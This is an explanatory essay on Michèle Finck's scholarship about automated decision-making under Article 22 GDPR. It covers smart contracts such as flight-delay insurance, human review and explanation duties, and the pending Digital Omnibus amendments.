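# Michèle Finck on automated decision-making, administrative law and the GDPR

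## Finck's writings on automated decisions and the law they interpret

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software, from simple rules to machine learning, to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, offer a job interview or pay a public benefit. The central rule on ADM in the European Union is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Michèle Finck, Professor of Law and Artificial Intelligence at the University of Tübingen in Germany, wrote four works between 2019 and 2022 on that rule and the administrative law that applies alongside it.

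Finck received her doctorate in European law from Oxford in 2015. From 2017 she was a senior research fellow at a Max Planck Institute in Munich, where she worked mainly on data protection law, blockchain and AI, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Michèle Finck Appointed Professor of Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In 2021 she became the first holder of her chair at Tübingen. In July 2026 the University of Tübingen, in *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026), announced her appointment to the Scientific Panel under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Panel's independent experts support the authorities that enforce the Act and advise them on when a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Such a finding can lead to the model being restricted or withdrawn. Finck's work on automated decision-making is earlier,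 from when the AI Act was a draft or did not yet exist.

### Four works, 2019 to 2022

A smart contract is code that executes automatically once a set condition is met, usually on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. In *Smart Contracts as a Form of Solely Automated Processing Under the GDPR*, published in *International Data Privacy Law*, Finck (2019) concluded that such code falls under Article 22. The University of Tübingen's *Publications* page lists the article as "Smart Contracts as Automated Decision-Making under Article 22 GDPR".

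Finck's other solo work, *Automated Decision-Making and Transparency in Administrative Law* (2020), is a chapter of an Oxford handbook on comparative administrative law. It examines what machine learning offers public authorities and how it affects established principles, with transparency as the test case. The chapter began as a 2019 working paper, in which Finck attributed the appeal of machine learning to its speed, efficiency and detection of correlations that people may miss.

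Two years later, Michèle Finck, who works at Tübingen, returned to public authorities in a paper with Melanie Fink (no *c*) of Leiden University in the Netherlands. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (Fink and Finck, 2022) examined the duty to give reasons, which obliges EU public bodies to state why they decided as they did. Fink and Finck considered whether that duty still means anything when a body relies on an AI system to inform its decision, and whether data protection law and the draft AI Act help. They concluded that the duty is a useful starting point but has gaps, which neither data protection law nor the draft Act filled.

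The last of the four, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, is mostly a work of computer science. Finck wrote it with Sebastian Bordt, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg, all at Tübingen, for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued that post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a second method produces afterwards, cannot serve their legal purpose when the giver and the receiver have opposing interests, as a bank and a rejected borrower do.

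### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Under the GDPR, the *data subject* is the identifiable person the personal data are about. The *data controller* is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process those data, and is therefore responsible for compliance. In the loan example, the applicant is the data subject and the bank is the controller.

Article 22 of the GDPR has four paragraphs. The wording here follows the regulation itself, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

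Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives data subjects the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict creditworthiness or performance at work. The restriction applies only when there is a decision, no human plays a meaningful part in it, and it has such an effect. Refusing someone a benefit changes their legal position. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement as examples of similarly significant effects.

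The paragraph is worded as a right, but Bordt and colleagues describe it as a qualified prohibition. The EU's data protection authorities, then called the Article 29 Working Party, did the same in their non-binding 2018 guidelines on Article 22. Under a prohibition, a controller has to find an exception before it switches the system on, whereas if Article 22 gave only a right to object, the controller could automate freely until somebody complained.

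**Paragraph 2** lists the exceptions. A solely automated decision is permissible if

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller,
- EU or national law authorises it and also lays down suitable safeguards, or
- the data subject has given explicit consent.

Paragraph 3 sets the minimum safeguards that a controller must provide when it bases such decisions on a contract or consent. The people affected can obtain human intervention, which means review by a person with power to change the outcome. They can also express their point of view and contest the decision. The paragraph does not cover decisions authorised by a law. That law must contain its own safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify what they must be. A tax office or benefits agency will usually act under a statute rather than a contract, so a citizen's protection depends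 on that statute and on administrative law.

Paragraph 4 tightens the rule for sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories: health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious belief, trade union membership, sexual orientation and a few others. To base a decision on such data, the controller needs not only an exception from paragraph 2 but also either the person's explicit consent to the use of those data or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards are required in both cases. An insurer therefore cannot let software make a decision based on medical records merely because a contract calls for one.

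Scholars have argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and to be told their significance and envisaged consequences. Article 22 does not contain the word "explanation". Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the particular decision, and it is part of the preamble, which is not binding in the way the articles are.

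The 2016 wording may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the proposed changes on a copy of the Regulation. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported a day later, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The text above remains the law until those negotiations end in an agreement.

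### Where the rule came from

The rule is two decades older than the GDPR. Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1995), which the GDPR replaced, gave people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. The European Commission, which drafted the Directive, feared that as software grew more sophisticated, its results would look so objective and so hard to dispute that human decision-makers would give them too much weight and abdicate their responsibility. This is now called automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong.

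This worry is about people who defer to the machine, but the rule concerns decisions that the machine takes alone. To cover such deference, the drafters treated strict application of the system's result as a solely automated decision. They thought software could assist, but human judgement had to have a place. An employer who rejected a job-seeker purely because of a computerised psychological test would break the rule, even though a person signed the letter. Article 22 inherited the question of how much judgement a person must add before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

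The drafters also gave two examples of what they meant to exclude. The first was a firm that sends a brochure to people selected by a computer, which they did not consider a decision against anyone. The second was a cash dispenser that refuses a withdrawal because the customer has exceeded his credit limit. The machine decides alone and the customer goes without his money, but the draft covered only decisions that applied a personality profile, and the machine has not drawn one up. The final Directive kept a version of this limit by covering only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as reliability or conduct.

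Article 22, by contrast, covers automated processing "including profiling", which on its face includes processing that involves no profile. The old reason for excluding cash dispensers therefore no longer applies, although a refused withdrawal may still not affect anyone significantly enough for the article to apply. Most smart contracts do not profile anyone, so Finck's question about them would have been much easier to dismiss under the old wording.

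The European Parliament wanted the Directive to permit automated decisions to which the person had consented. The Commission refused, arguing that consent protects little when the parties are unequal, and again used the job-seeker as its example. The GDPR nevertheless made explicit consent one of its three exceptions. Human intervention, by contrast, has a direct precedent in how the Directive's drafters treated credit scoring. They accepted that a lender might grant loans on a score alone, but suggested that if the score was negative, the lender should delay its final answer until a person had studied the case.

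### The neighbouring laws

Regulation 2018/1725 (EUDPR) is the counterpart of the GDPR for the EU's own institutions, and its Article 24 closely follows the GDPR's Article 22. The duty to give reasons, based on Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, exists so that people can challenge the decisions of EU bodies and courts can review them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, grades AI systems by risk and sets heavy requirements for high-risk ones, including many used in education, employment and law enforcement.

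### Fixed rules and learned models

Article 22 does not distinguish between kinds of software, but Finck's conclusions depend on that distinction, because her article on smart contracts deals with code that follows written rules, while her later work deals largely with systems that learn from data.

Suppose a bank's program contains a rule that refuses a loan to anyone who earns less than 30,000 euros a year. Somebody chose that number, and anybody who can read the code can find it. An applicant who earns 28,000 euros has a complete reason for her refusal and knows what would have changed the result. Most smart contracts work this way, but code on a blockchain has no direct access to outside information. It depends on an *oracle*, the person or data feed that reports whether the contract's condition has been met. If the oracle wrongly reports that a parcel never arrived, the contract will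 execute a clear rule and reach the wrong result.

A machine-learning model is instead built from data. In the set-up that Bordt and colleagues describe, each person is a row of numbers *x*, one for each recorded feature, such as age or income, and there may be dozens or hundreds of features. The developer collects training data, pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) of people and known outcomes. For loans, *y* might record whether a past borrower repaid. A learning algorithm uses these pairs to construct a decision function *f*. For a new applicant, the system computes *y* = *f*(*x*), which is either a yes or no or a risk score that the bank uses to decide.

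The developer chooses the data, features and learning method, but nobody writes the rule that refuses a particular loan applicant. There may be no income threshold to quote to her, since the effect of income can depend on her age, debts and other data. Someone could print out the whole function and still not have a reason for the refusal. Bordt and colleagues point out that for complicated functions, there is no mathematically unique way to determine how much each feature contributed. Post-hoc methods give different kinds of approximation. One method will identify low income as relevant to the refusal, while another will show that the applicant would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more.

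The contrast is less clear in practice. Developers can restrict a learned model so that people can read it, and the technical literature calls such models inherently interpretable. A benefits system with thousands of handwritten rules, meanwhile, can be too complex for the officials who run it to understand. Still, the two typically raise different legal difficulties. With a smart contract, the reason for the outcome is seldom in doubt, and the questions are whether carrying out a rule counts as a decision at all and what a human reviewer can do once the code has moved the money. With a learned model, the reviewer may have full power to change the outcome but no settled explanation of why the system recommended it.

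Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the final AI Act distinguishes between systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which it covers, and software that only executes rules written by people, which it excludes according to its preamble. A simple smart contract can therefore fall under Article 22 but outside the AI Act. The draft available to Finck and her co-authors in 2022 defined AI broadly enough to include some systems built on handwritten logic.

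## When a smart contract counts as a solely automated decision

A smart contract needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR only if it makes a decision, without meaningful human involvement, that has legal or similarly significant effects. Finck concluded that smart contracts fall under the article and also used them to show uncertainties in the rule. Several of these appear when one applies the rule to an ordinary product.

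Flight-delay insurance can be written as a smart contract. A traveller might pay 12 euros for a policy that pays her 150 euros if her flight lands at least three hours late (the figures are illustrative). The insurer runs the policy as code on a blockchain. When the plane lands, the code gets the length of the delay from an air-traffic data feed, checks it against the three-hour threshold, and either sends the money or closes the policy. No employee looks at the claim. The French insurer AXA launched such a product, called fizzy, in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

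Finck called such code "neither necessarily smart nor a contract". It is not smart because it only compares two numbers and cannot interpret the terms of a policy. The oracle, here the data feed, has to supply one of those numbers.

The traveller and the insurer made their contract when she bought the policy, and the code only carries out the insurer's side. Other smart contracts have no agreement behind them, such as code that moves tokens between two accounts of the same owner. National contract law determines whether code can itself be the agreement. One of the exceptions requires a contract between the data subject and the controller, and a program does not meet that requirement just because it is called a smart contract.

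### Does the code decide anything?

The GDPR does not define "decision". Finck read the word widely enough to include code that mechanically applies a rule. Her reading has some support in Recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure". She also compared smart contracts to speed cameras. Under the Working Party guidelines, fining drivers purely on a camera's evidence is automated decision-making, even if nobody profiles them. A program that issues a fine when the camera records 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone works much like a smart contract that sends 150 euros when its data feed records 190 minutes against a threshold of 180. Neither program has any discretion, so if the fine is a decision, it is hard to see why the payout is not.

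Finck was less sure about code that levies value added tax (VAT). Suppose a smart contract handles a sale and automatically sends the tax to the authorities. It seems odd to call this a decision, since the statute sets the rate, the seller sets the price, and the code multiplies the two.

But that doubt is difficult to confine to tax, because the policy also fixed the traveller's payout in advance. Article 22 does not separate the fine and the payout, which depend on a fact that somebody has to establish (a speed or a delay), from the tax on a sale, where the parties already know the price and the rate. One could argue that this difference matters, but a seller who loses money because the code applied the wrong rate has much the same interest in contesting the result as a traveller whose delay the feed misreported.

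In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU also adopted a wide reading, in a case about credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to meet their payments, and sells them to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the bureau disclosed only the general method and treated the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it had made no decision, since the bank had decided whether to lend.

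The Court disagreed in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), holding that "decision" is a broad concept that can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Producing the score is itself a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract with that person. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant could not demand an account of the scoring from the bureau, and the bank usually could not provide one.

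This supports Finck's reading of "decision". If the result of a calculation can be a decision, there is much less reason for her hesitation about VAT, and the better ground for excluding trivial calculations is that they have no significant effects. But the judgment does not settle the matter for all smart contracts, because SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person and the Court did not have to rule on code that evaluates nobody.

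### People wrote the code

An insurer might object that its policy involves too much human judgement for the result to be called "solely" automated. Its employees chose the three-hour threshold and the sum, a programmer translated both into code, and the traveller accepted the terms.

Finck argued that only the execution of a smart contract counts when determining whether a decision is solely automated. She relied on Article 22(2)(a), which permits solely automated decisions that are necessary for the "performance" of a contract. People normally draft a contract before anyone performs it. If their drafting took the later decision outside Article 22(1), such decisions would need no exception, and the reference to performance would be almost redundant.

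The argument is good, and it extends beyond contracts. All software has human authors at some stage, so a rule that counted their work as involvement in each later decision would exempt nearly every automated decision. This is consistent with *SCHUFA*, where the Court treated the bureau's scores as solely automated even though people had designed the scoring method.

The judgment complicates the word "execution", because the Court treated the production of the score as the decision, even though the bank acted later. An insurer's code may also depend on outputs from other firms. The flight feed probably involves no decision about the traveller, as it describes an aircraft and may contain no personal data. But suppose the insurer also buys a fraud score for each customer and programs the code to withhold payment when the score exceeds a set value. The code then follows the score in every case,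 which is stronger reliance than the Court required. The firm that sells the score would probably be taking a decision under Article 22 before the insurer's code has moved any money.

A smart contract's decision may not be solely automated if it relies on a human oracle. If a flight-delay insurance policy paid only for delays that were the airline's fault, and an independent assessor ruled on each one, the assessor would supply the judgement on which payment depended. Someone who merely copies the landing time from a screen supplies no such judgement.

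### Legal effects without a threshold

The policy also has to produce legal effects or affect the traveller in a similarly significant way. A payment of 150 euros is unlikely to affect her much, but it settles a debt that the insurer owes under the contract, which is a legal effect. It is less clear whether a refusal has one. If the feed wrongly reports a delay of 170 minutes, the code pays nothing, but the traveller keeps any claim she has under the policy and could sue. However, the data protection authorities' guidelines count effects on a person's rights under a contract as legal effects, and a traveller whose insurer has closed her policy would have good reason to rely on that.

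Finck worried about how broadly Article 22 could apply. It requires other effects to be significant, but sets no express minimum for legal effects. A vending machine that accepts a coin and releases a chocolate bar concludes and performs a contract of sale, so on a literal reading it makes a decision with legal effects. Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, described the vending machine as the primitive ancestor of smart contracts.

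The GDPR applies only to personal data, which excludes a vending machine that takes coins without identifying its customers. But the literal reading still leads to an absurd result when the machine charges a registered account. The best answer is probably the word "similarly", which implies that legal effects are a kind of significant effect. That would make little sense if the most trivial sale counted. The authorities likewise wrote in their guidelines that Article 22 covers only effects with a serious impact. This reading would exclude the vending machine from Article 22, but it might also exclude many flight-delay policies, at least those that pay small sums. Finck's conclusion about smart contracts as a class therefore depends heavily on how serious an effect must be, which the GDPR leaves open.

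### Are most smart contracts too simple?

Eszteri (2025), in *The Data Protection Issues of Smart Contracts*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that the commands a smart contract executes are generally too simple to count as automated decision-making under the GDPR, and that their privacy risks do not justify applying Article 22 in most cases. He made an exception for smart contracts supported and optimised by machine learning, which could be decision-making systems of the kind Article 22 restricts. Using smart grids and smart metering as a practical example, he tried to separate the rules for simple contracts from those for AI-backed ones.

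This view is appealing because it exempts the flight-delay policy and the vending machine from a demanding rule, and reserves that rule for systems whose workings people cannot readily follow.

Article 22 sets conditions about who makes the decision and how it affects the person, and does not mention complexity. Simplicity is also a poor guide to risk. A smart meter with a single instruction, to cut off the electricity after two missed payments, could leave a family without heating in January. A music service may use a far more complex model to choose the next song, with no effect worth regulating.

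Recital 71 offers a better textual argument for a narrow reading than complexity does, because it describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of the data subject. The flight policy only measures how late an aircraft was, and would treat every passenger on board alike. If the recital controlled, much of Finck's case would fail, and the speed camera would no longer count as an example, unless driving too fast is a personal aspect. However, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot restore a condition that the article omits, and Article 22 no longer has the 1995 Directive's limit to processing that evaluates people.

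The GDPR's text supports Finck's argument about simple code better than Eszteri's. Eszteri is more convincing about the outcome, though, because many simple smart contracts will have effects too minor for the rule on automated decisions to cover.

### Law and consent as exceptions

If the policy does fall under Article 22(1), the insurer needs an exception, such as a law that authorises the decision. Public authorities are the main users of this exception, but Germany opened it to insurers. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, passed in 2017, allows solely automated decisions on claims under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the customer's request. It also allows some refusals, but only when the insurer applies binding fee scales for medical treatment. A German insurer could therefore use this provision to automate paying the traveller's claim but not refusing it, which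 is awkward because the code does both with a single comparison.

The insurer could instead ask for explicit consent. The traveller would have to agree specifically to the automated decision in an express statement, so buying the policy would not be enough. Her consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful under the GDPR if the insurer refuses to sell her the policy without it, unless the processing is necessary for the contract.

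Finck pointed out that blockchain technology can make it difficult to act on a withdrawal of consent. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. But on a typical blockchain, nobody can edit the code once it is running. If the traveller withdraws her consent the day before the flight, the contract will still execute when the feed reports the delay. The insurer then takes a solely automated decision without a valid exception, and may be unable to prevent it.

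This is more a problem of design than of principle. A programmer can include a function that suspends the policy and sends the claim to an employee. But she must add it before anyone gives consent, and each such function reduces the certainty of execution that made the blockchain attractive. Without such a function, consent is a weak basis from the start.

### "Necessary" for a contract, and the Digital Omnibus

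The remaining exception, for decisions necessary to enter into or perform a contract, fits the policy best. The 1995 Directive allowed decisions taken "in the course of" entering into or performing a contract, provided that the person got what she had asked for or had suitable safeguards. The GDPR is stricter and requires the decision to be "necessary", a word the data protection authorities interpreted strictly in their guidelines. An automated decision is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. As a case that might qualify, the guidelines described an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job, who could not practically identify suitable candidates without first using a machine to filter out irrelevant applications.

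An insurer has trouble with this test because clerks handled travel claims for decades. The insurer can answer that the traveller bought an immediate payout without a claim form, which clerks could not provide for a premium of 12 euros. This answer has some merit, but it lets a company make automation necessary by advertising it. A more cautious insurer would let the code pay claims automatically and send refusals to a clerk, which preserves most of the speed.

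The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the part of the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR, would remove most of this difficulty. Under its version of Article 22, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could also make it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the accompanying recital, under which a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one.

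At present the authorities ask whether the contract needs automation. Under the proposal, the contract would only have to need a decision, and every insurance contract needs somebody or something to decide claims. The insurer would still have to choose the less intrusive means, but the recital compares automated systems only with each other, not with a human clerk. The traveller's insurer could therefore automate refusals as well as payouts, subject to the safeguards in Article 22(3).

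The Commission also proposed to replace the article's opening, which gives a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with a statement that such decisions are allowed under listed conditions. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two can logically cover exactly the same cases, but courts would approach doubtful cases differently. The Court held in *SCHUFA* that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, and courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. They would have less reason to read the conditions of a permission that way.

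The member states at first seemed to reject the whole idea. In March 2026 EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed a draft compromise that dropped the changes to Article 22. Part of the proposal was back in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June. That draft restored the description of Article 22 as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but its recital appears to have kept the Commission's point about necessity, that a controller may automate a decision even though a human could take it. This would answer the objection about prohibition and permission while leaving the change that matters most to an insurer. The draft was not the final text, and the member states went on negotiating until October.

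Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position that the other member states adopted on 21 October, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. The privacy organisation noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament to the parts on the GDPR and electronic privacy (noyb, *Ranking*). In March, the heads of state and government called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026. Rudl reported that Parliament expects to have a position in February, so this package will miss that deadline.

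Opposition to the proposal continues. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) reported in November on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The Commission's wording would also apply to employment contracts, so an employer could let software reject applicants even if its staff had time to read every application.

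## Human review, explanation and responsibility under the GDPR

An insurer that automates flight-delay payouts on the basis of the traveller's consent or contractual necessity must also provide the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, including human intervention. Finck found this circular, because the law permits a solely automated decision only if a human can step in, but once a human takes a meaningful part, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply.

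Much of the circularity disappears if the review comes after the decision. Article 22(3) gives people a right to obtain human intervention, so the person affected has to ask for it. If an insurer's code settles 10,000 claims and 50 travellers ask for a review, no employee looks at the other 9,950, and even the 50 received an automated decision first. If an employee had to approve every result in advance, no decision would be solely automated, and the exceptions in Article 22(2) would have nothing to permit.

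Finck asked what human intervention is, when it must be available and who must provide it. The GDPR specifies only that the intervention must be "on the part of the controller".

### A reviewer who can change the outcome

The Working Party guidelines expect a reviewer to have the authority and capability to change the outcome, and to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything new that the data subject provides. Finck also required the authority to change the outcome. A call-centre employee who can read out the reason for refusing a claim but cannot reopen it does not meet the guidelines' standard.

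A reviewer's authority achieves little if the reviewer always defers to the software. The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated this automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computerised aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and did worse on the monitoring task than students without it. They also sometimes followed its wrong recommendations, even when fully reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise. Claims clerks work under different conditions, but a heavy caseload is unlikely to make them question the software more.

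With a smart contract, automation bias would usually mean trusting the oracle, the data feed the contract relies on. Suppose the feed wrongly reports a delay of 170 minutes and the traveller asks for a review. If the clerk checks the same feed, she will see the same 170 minutes and confirm the refusal. She has full authority to pay, but to catch the error she needs evidence from another source, such as the airport's own arrival record. Reviewing a learned model's decision is harder, because the reviewer cannot look up whether a loan applicant will repay.

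Finck's rule is that human review should be judged by what the reviewer actually does, whatever the company calls the procedure. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach in April 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. That case was about whether the decisions were solely automated, but the same standard makes sense for the safeguard in Article 22(3). Otherwise, a company could satisfy that safeguard with the same kind of empty approval that had failed to keep its decision outside Article 22.

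### Review after the money has moved

Finck read the Working Party guidelines as accepting review after the decision. The guidelines support her reading because they recommend, as one option, that a controller provide a link to an appeals process when it delivers the automated decision, with a timescale for the review and a named contact.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, has since applied this to blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). It published a first version for consultation in April 2025 and adopted the final text on 7 July 2026. The EDPB says that executing a smart contract "may, in some cases" be automated decision-making, which is more cautious than Finck's conclusion about smart contracts as a class. Where Article 22 applies, the controller must make human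 intervention possible and let people contest the decision even after the contract has executed, "regardless of what is registered on the blockchain".

This makes the permanence of the ledger less of an obstacle. If the reviewer finds that the flight was 190 minutes late, the insurer can send the traveller 150 euros by bank transfer, even though the blockchain will still show a refusal. The EDPB similarly accepts that a controller can in some cases satisfy the right to have incorrect data corrected by adding a later transaction that cancels the earlier one, although both remain visible.

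Mistakes are harder to correct when the code has paid the wrong person. If a rental platform's smart contract sends a tenant's deposit of 1,200 euros to the landlord, who withdraws it the same day, a reviewer at the platform can decide that the tenant was right but cannot take the money back. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR, so the platform would need to have planned for this, for instance by delaying withdrawals or keeping a reserve to repay tenants.

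### Who has to provide the review

Blockchains make it difficult to identify the controller who must provide the review. A blockchain runs on *nodes*, computers that each keep a copy of the ledger and help check new transactions. Finck thought the blockchain's operators and the providers of applications on it were probably joint controllers, who together determine the purposes and means of the processing. For the flight policy, the insurer is the application provider.

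The Court of Justice of the EU had already interpreted joint control broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018), it held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page, who received only anonymous statistics, was still a joint controller with Facebook for visitors' data. By that logic, an insurer cannot avoid responsibility by building on infrastructure that others run. It is less clear that the people who run the infrastructure are responsible for the insurer's claims.

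Under Article 26 of the GDPR, joint controllers must divide their duties between them, but the data subject can exercise her rights against any of them. The traveller could therefore legally ask any node operator for a review. But an operator who keeps one of several thousand copies of the ledger cannot reopen her claim and may not know she exists. Joint control can thus leave many people responsible for a decision that few or none of them can change. This does little harm while there is an insurer she can contact, but if the code has no identifiable company behind it, the node operators may be the only people she can ask.

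Node operators have power when they act together. In 2016 an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from an investment fund called The DAO that ran as a smart contract. Most operators then installed new software that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it, while a minority kept the old chain. The community argued bitterly about the change, and nobody could organise a similar one to resolve a disputed payout of 150 euros.

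For the EDPB, whether a node operator is a controller depends on its influence. An operator that only checks whether a transaction has the right format and whether the sender can carry it out might not be a controller. Operators may be controllers if they have a decisive influence over the purposes and essential means of the processing, for instance by choosing which transactions to include or by agreeing to change the rules of the chain, as Ethereum's operators did. The EDPB strongly encourages such operators to form a consortium or other legal entity, which would then be the controller.

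This is narrower than Finck's view, and probably better for accountability, because it puts the duty on people who can do something about the result. But it may leave nobody responsible for code on a public chain if its provider has disappeared and no operator has decisive influence. The EDPB tries to prevent this by telling organisations to favour permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who may take part. It says organisations with good reasons not to use one should also consider whether they need a blockchain at all. Some respondents to the consultation complained that the guidelines "ban public blockchains", but the EDPB (2026) kept its preference, explaining that permissioned chains make it easier to allocate responsibilities. That advice is useful to an insurer choosing its technology, but it doesn't help the customers of code that is already running.

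### Two signatures out of three

Programmers can also write human involvement into the smart contract itself. Finck discussed an arrangement between a buyer, a seller and an arbitrator in which the code executes only if two of the three sign.

Suppose the buyer orders a used laptop and pays 400 euros into the smart contract. The buyer, seller and arbitrator each hold a cryptographic key, and none of them can move the money alone. If the laptop works, the buyer and seller both sign and the code pays the seller. If it arrives broken and the seller accepts this, they both sign for a refund. If they disagree, the arbitrator examines the evidence and signs with whichever side is right.

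Finck doubted that this kind of prior approval satisfies Article 22(3), which lets people contest a decision. When the parties sign, there is no decision yet to contest. After the second signature, the code releases the payment, and the design provides no further review. A buyer who signs on delivery and discovers the next day that the battery is dead has already used her only chance of human intervention.

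There is another reason to doubt that the design complies with Article 22. If two people actually consider each payment, the result is probably not solely automated, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply. That is fine if the signatures involve some judgement. But the seller's software might sign as soon as the courier reports delivery, and the arbitrator's software might sign whenever the seller does. The contract would then have its two signatures without anyone having looked at the laptop, and Article 22 would apply under Finck's rule that facts count over form.

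Built-in arbitration fits Article 22(3) better. The code executes as usual, but anyone who disputes the result can take it to an arbitrator who can change it. The flight insurer could program its policy to set aside 150 euros for 30 days after each refusal. A traveller who disagreed would send the arbitrator her version of events and the airport's arrival record, and if she was right, the arbitrator would sign an instruction releasing the money. She would get a human reviewer, a chance to give her side and a way to contest the refusal, while undisputed claims would still be handled automatically. This also satisfies the EDPB's demand that people can contest a decision after the contract has executed, which the two-signature design does not.

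Article 22(3) requires intervention on the part of the controller, but an arbitrator is supposed to be independent of both sides. The insurer can probably satisfy this requirement by appointing the arbitrator and agreeing in advance to follow the ruling. The arbitrator's independence should, if anything, make the review more useful to the traveller. She must still be able to go to court afterwards, because Article 79 guarantees a judicial remedy.

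### A switch to stop the code

EU law already requires some smart contracts to have a mechanism for safe termination or interruption. This requirement is in Article 36 of the Data Act, a 2023 regulation on access to data that has applied since September 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article also requires robust access controls, archiving of the code and transaction data, and consistency with the underlying agreement. These rules cover only smart contracts used to carry out agreements to share data, and apply to vendors of applications that use them and businesses that deploy them for others.

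The flight policy is therefore outside Article 36. Even if it were covered, an off switch would not provide the review that Article 22(3) requires. It could stop the policy from executing after the traveller withdraws her consent, or prevent more wrong refusals once the insurer notices that the feed is faulty. But it would not help a traveller whose claim the code had already refused, and Article 36 gives her no right to have the switch used. Still, the Data Act undermines any argument that smart contracts are unstoppable by nature, since it requires vendors to build ones that people can stop.

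The Digital Omnibus would remove this requirement by deleting Article 36. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supported the deletion, arguing that the provision is impracticable. Article 36 remains in force while the package is pending, and deleting it would not affect the duty to provide human intervention.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

A traveller can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reason. Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the GDPR would effectively give people a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Several scholars soon disagreed about whether the regulation's binding articles imply such a right.

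Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. The legislature had considered putting a right to the second kind of explanation in Article 22, but left it in the non-binding Recital 71. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide "meaningful information" when they collect or obtain the data, which is normally before any decision has been made. Article 15 lets people request information later, but it uses the same words, so Wachter and her co-authors gave them the same meaning there. On this view, a rejected borrower could learn what kinds of data the bank's system uses, but not why it rejected her.

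Selbst and Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also questioned the distinction between the system and the decision, because someone who knows her own inputs and how the system turns inputs into results can work out why it decided as it did. This is convincing for the flight policy, where the rule is a single comparison, but less so for a model with hundreds of interacting features.

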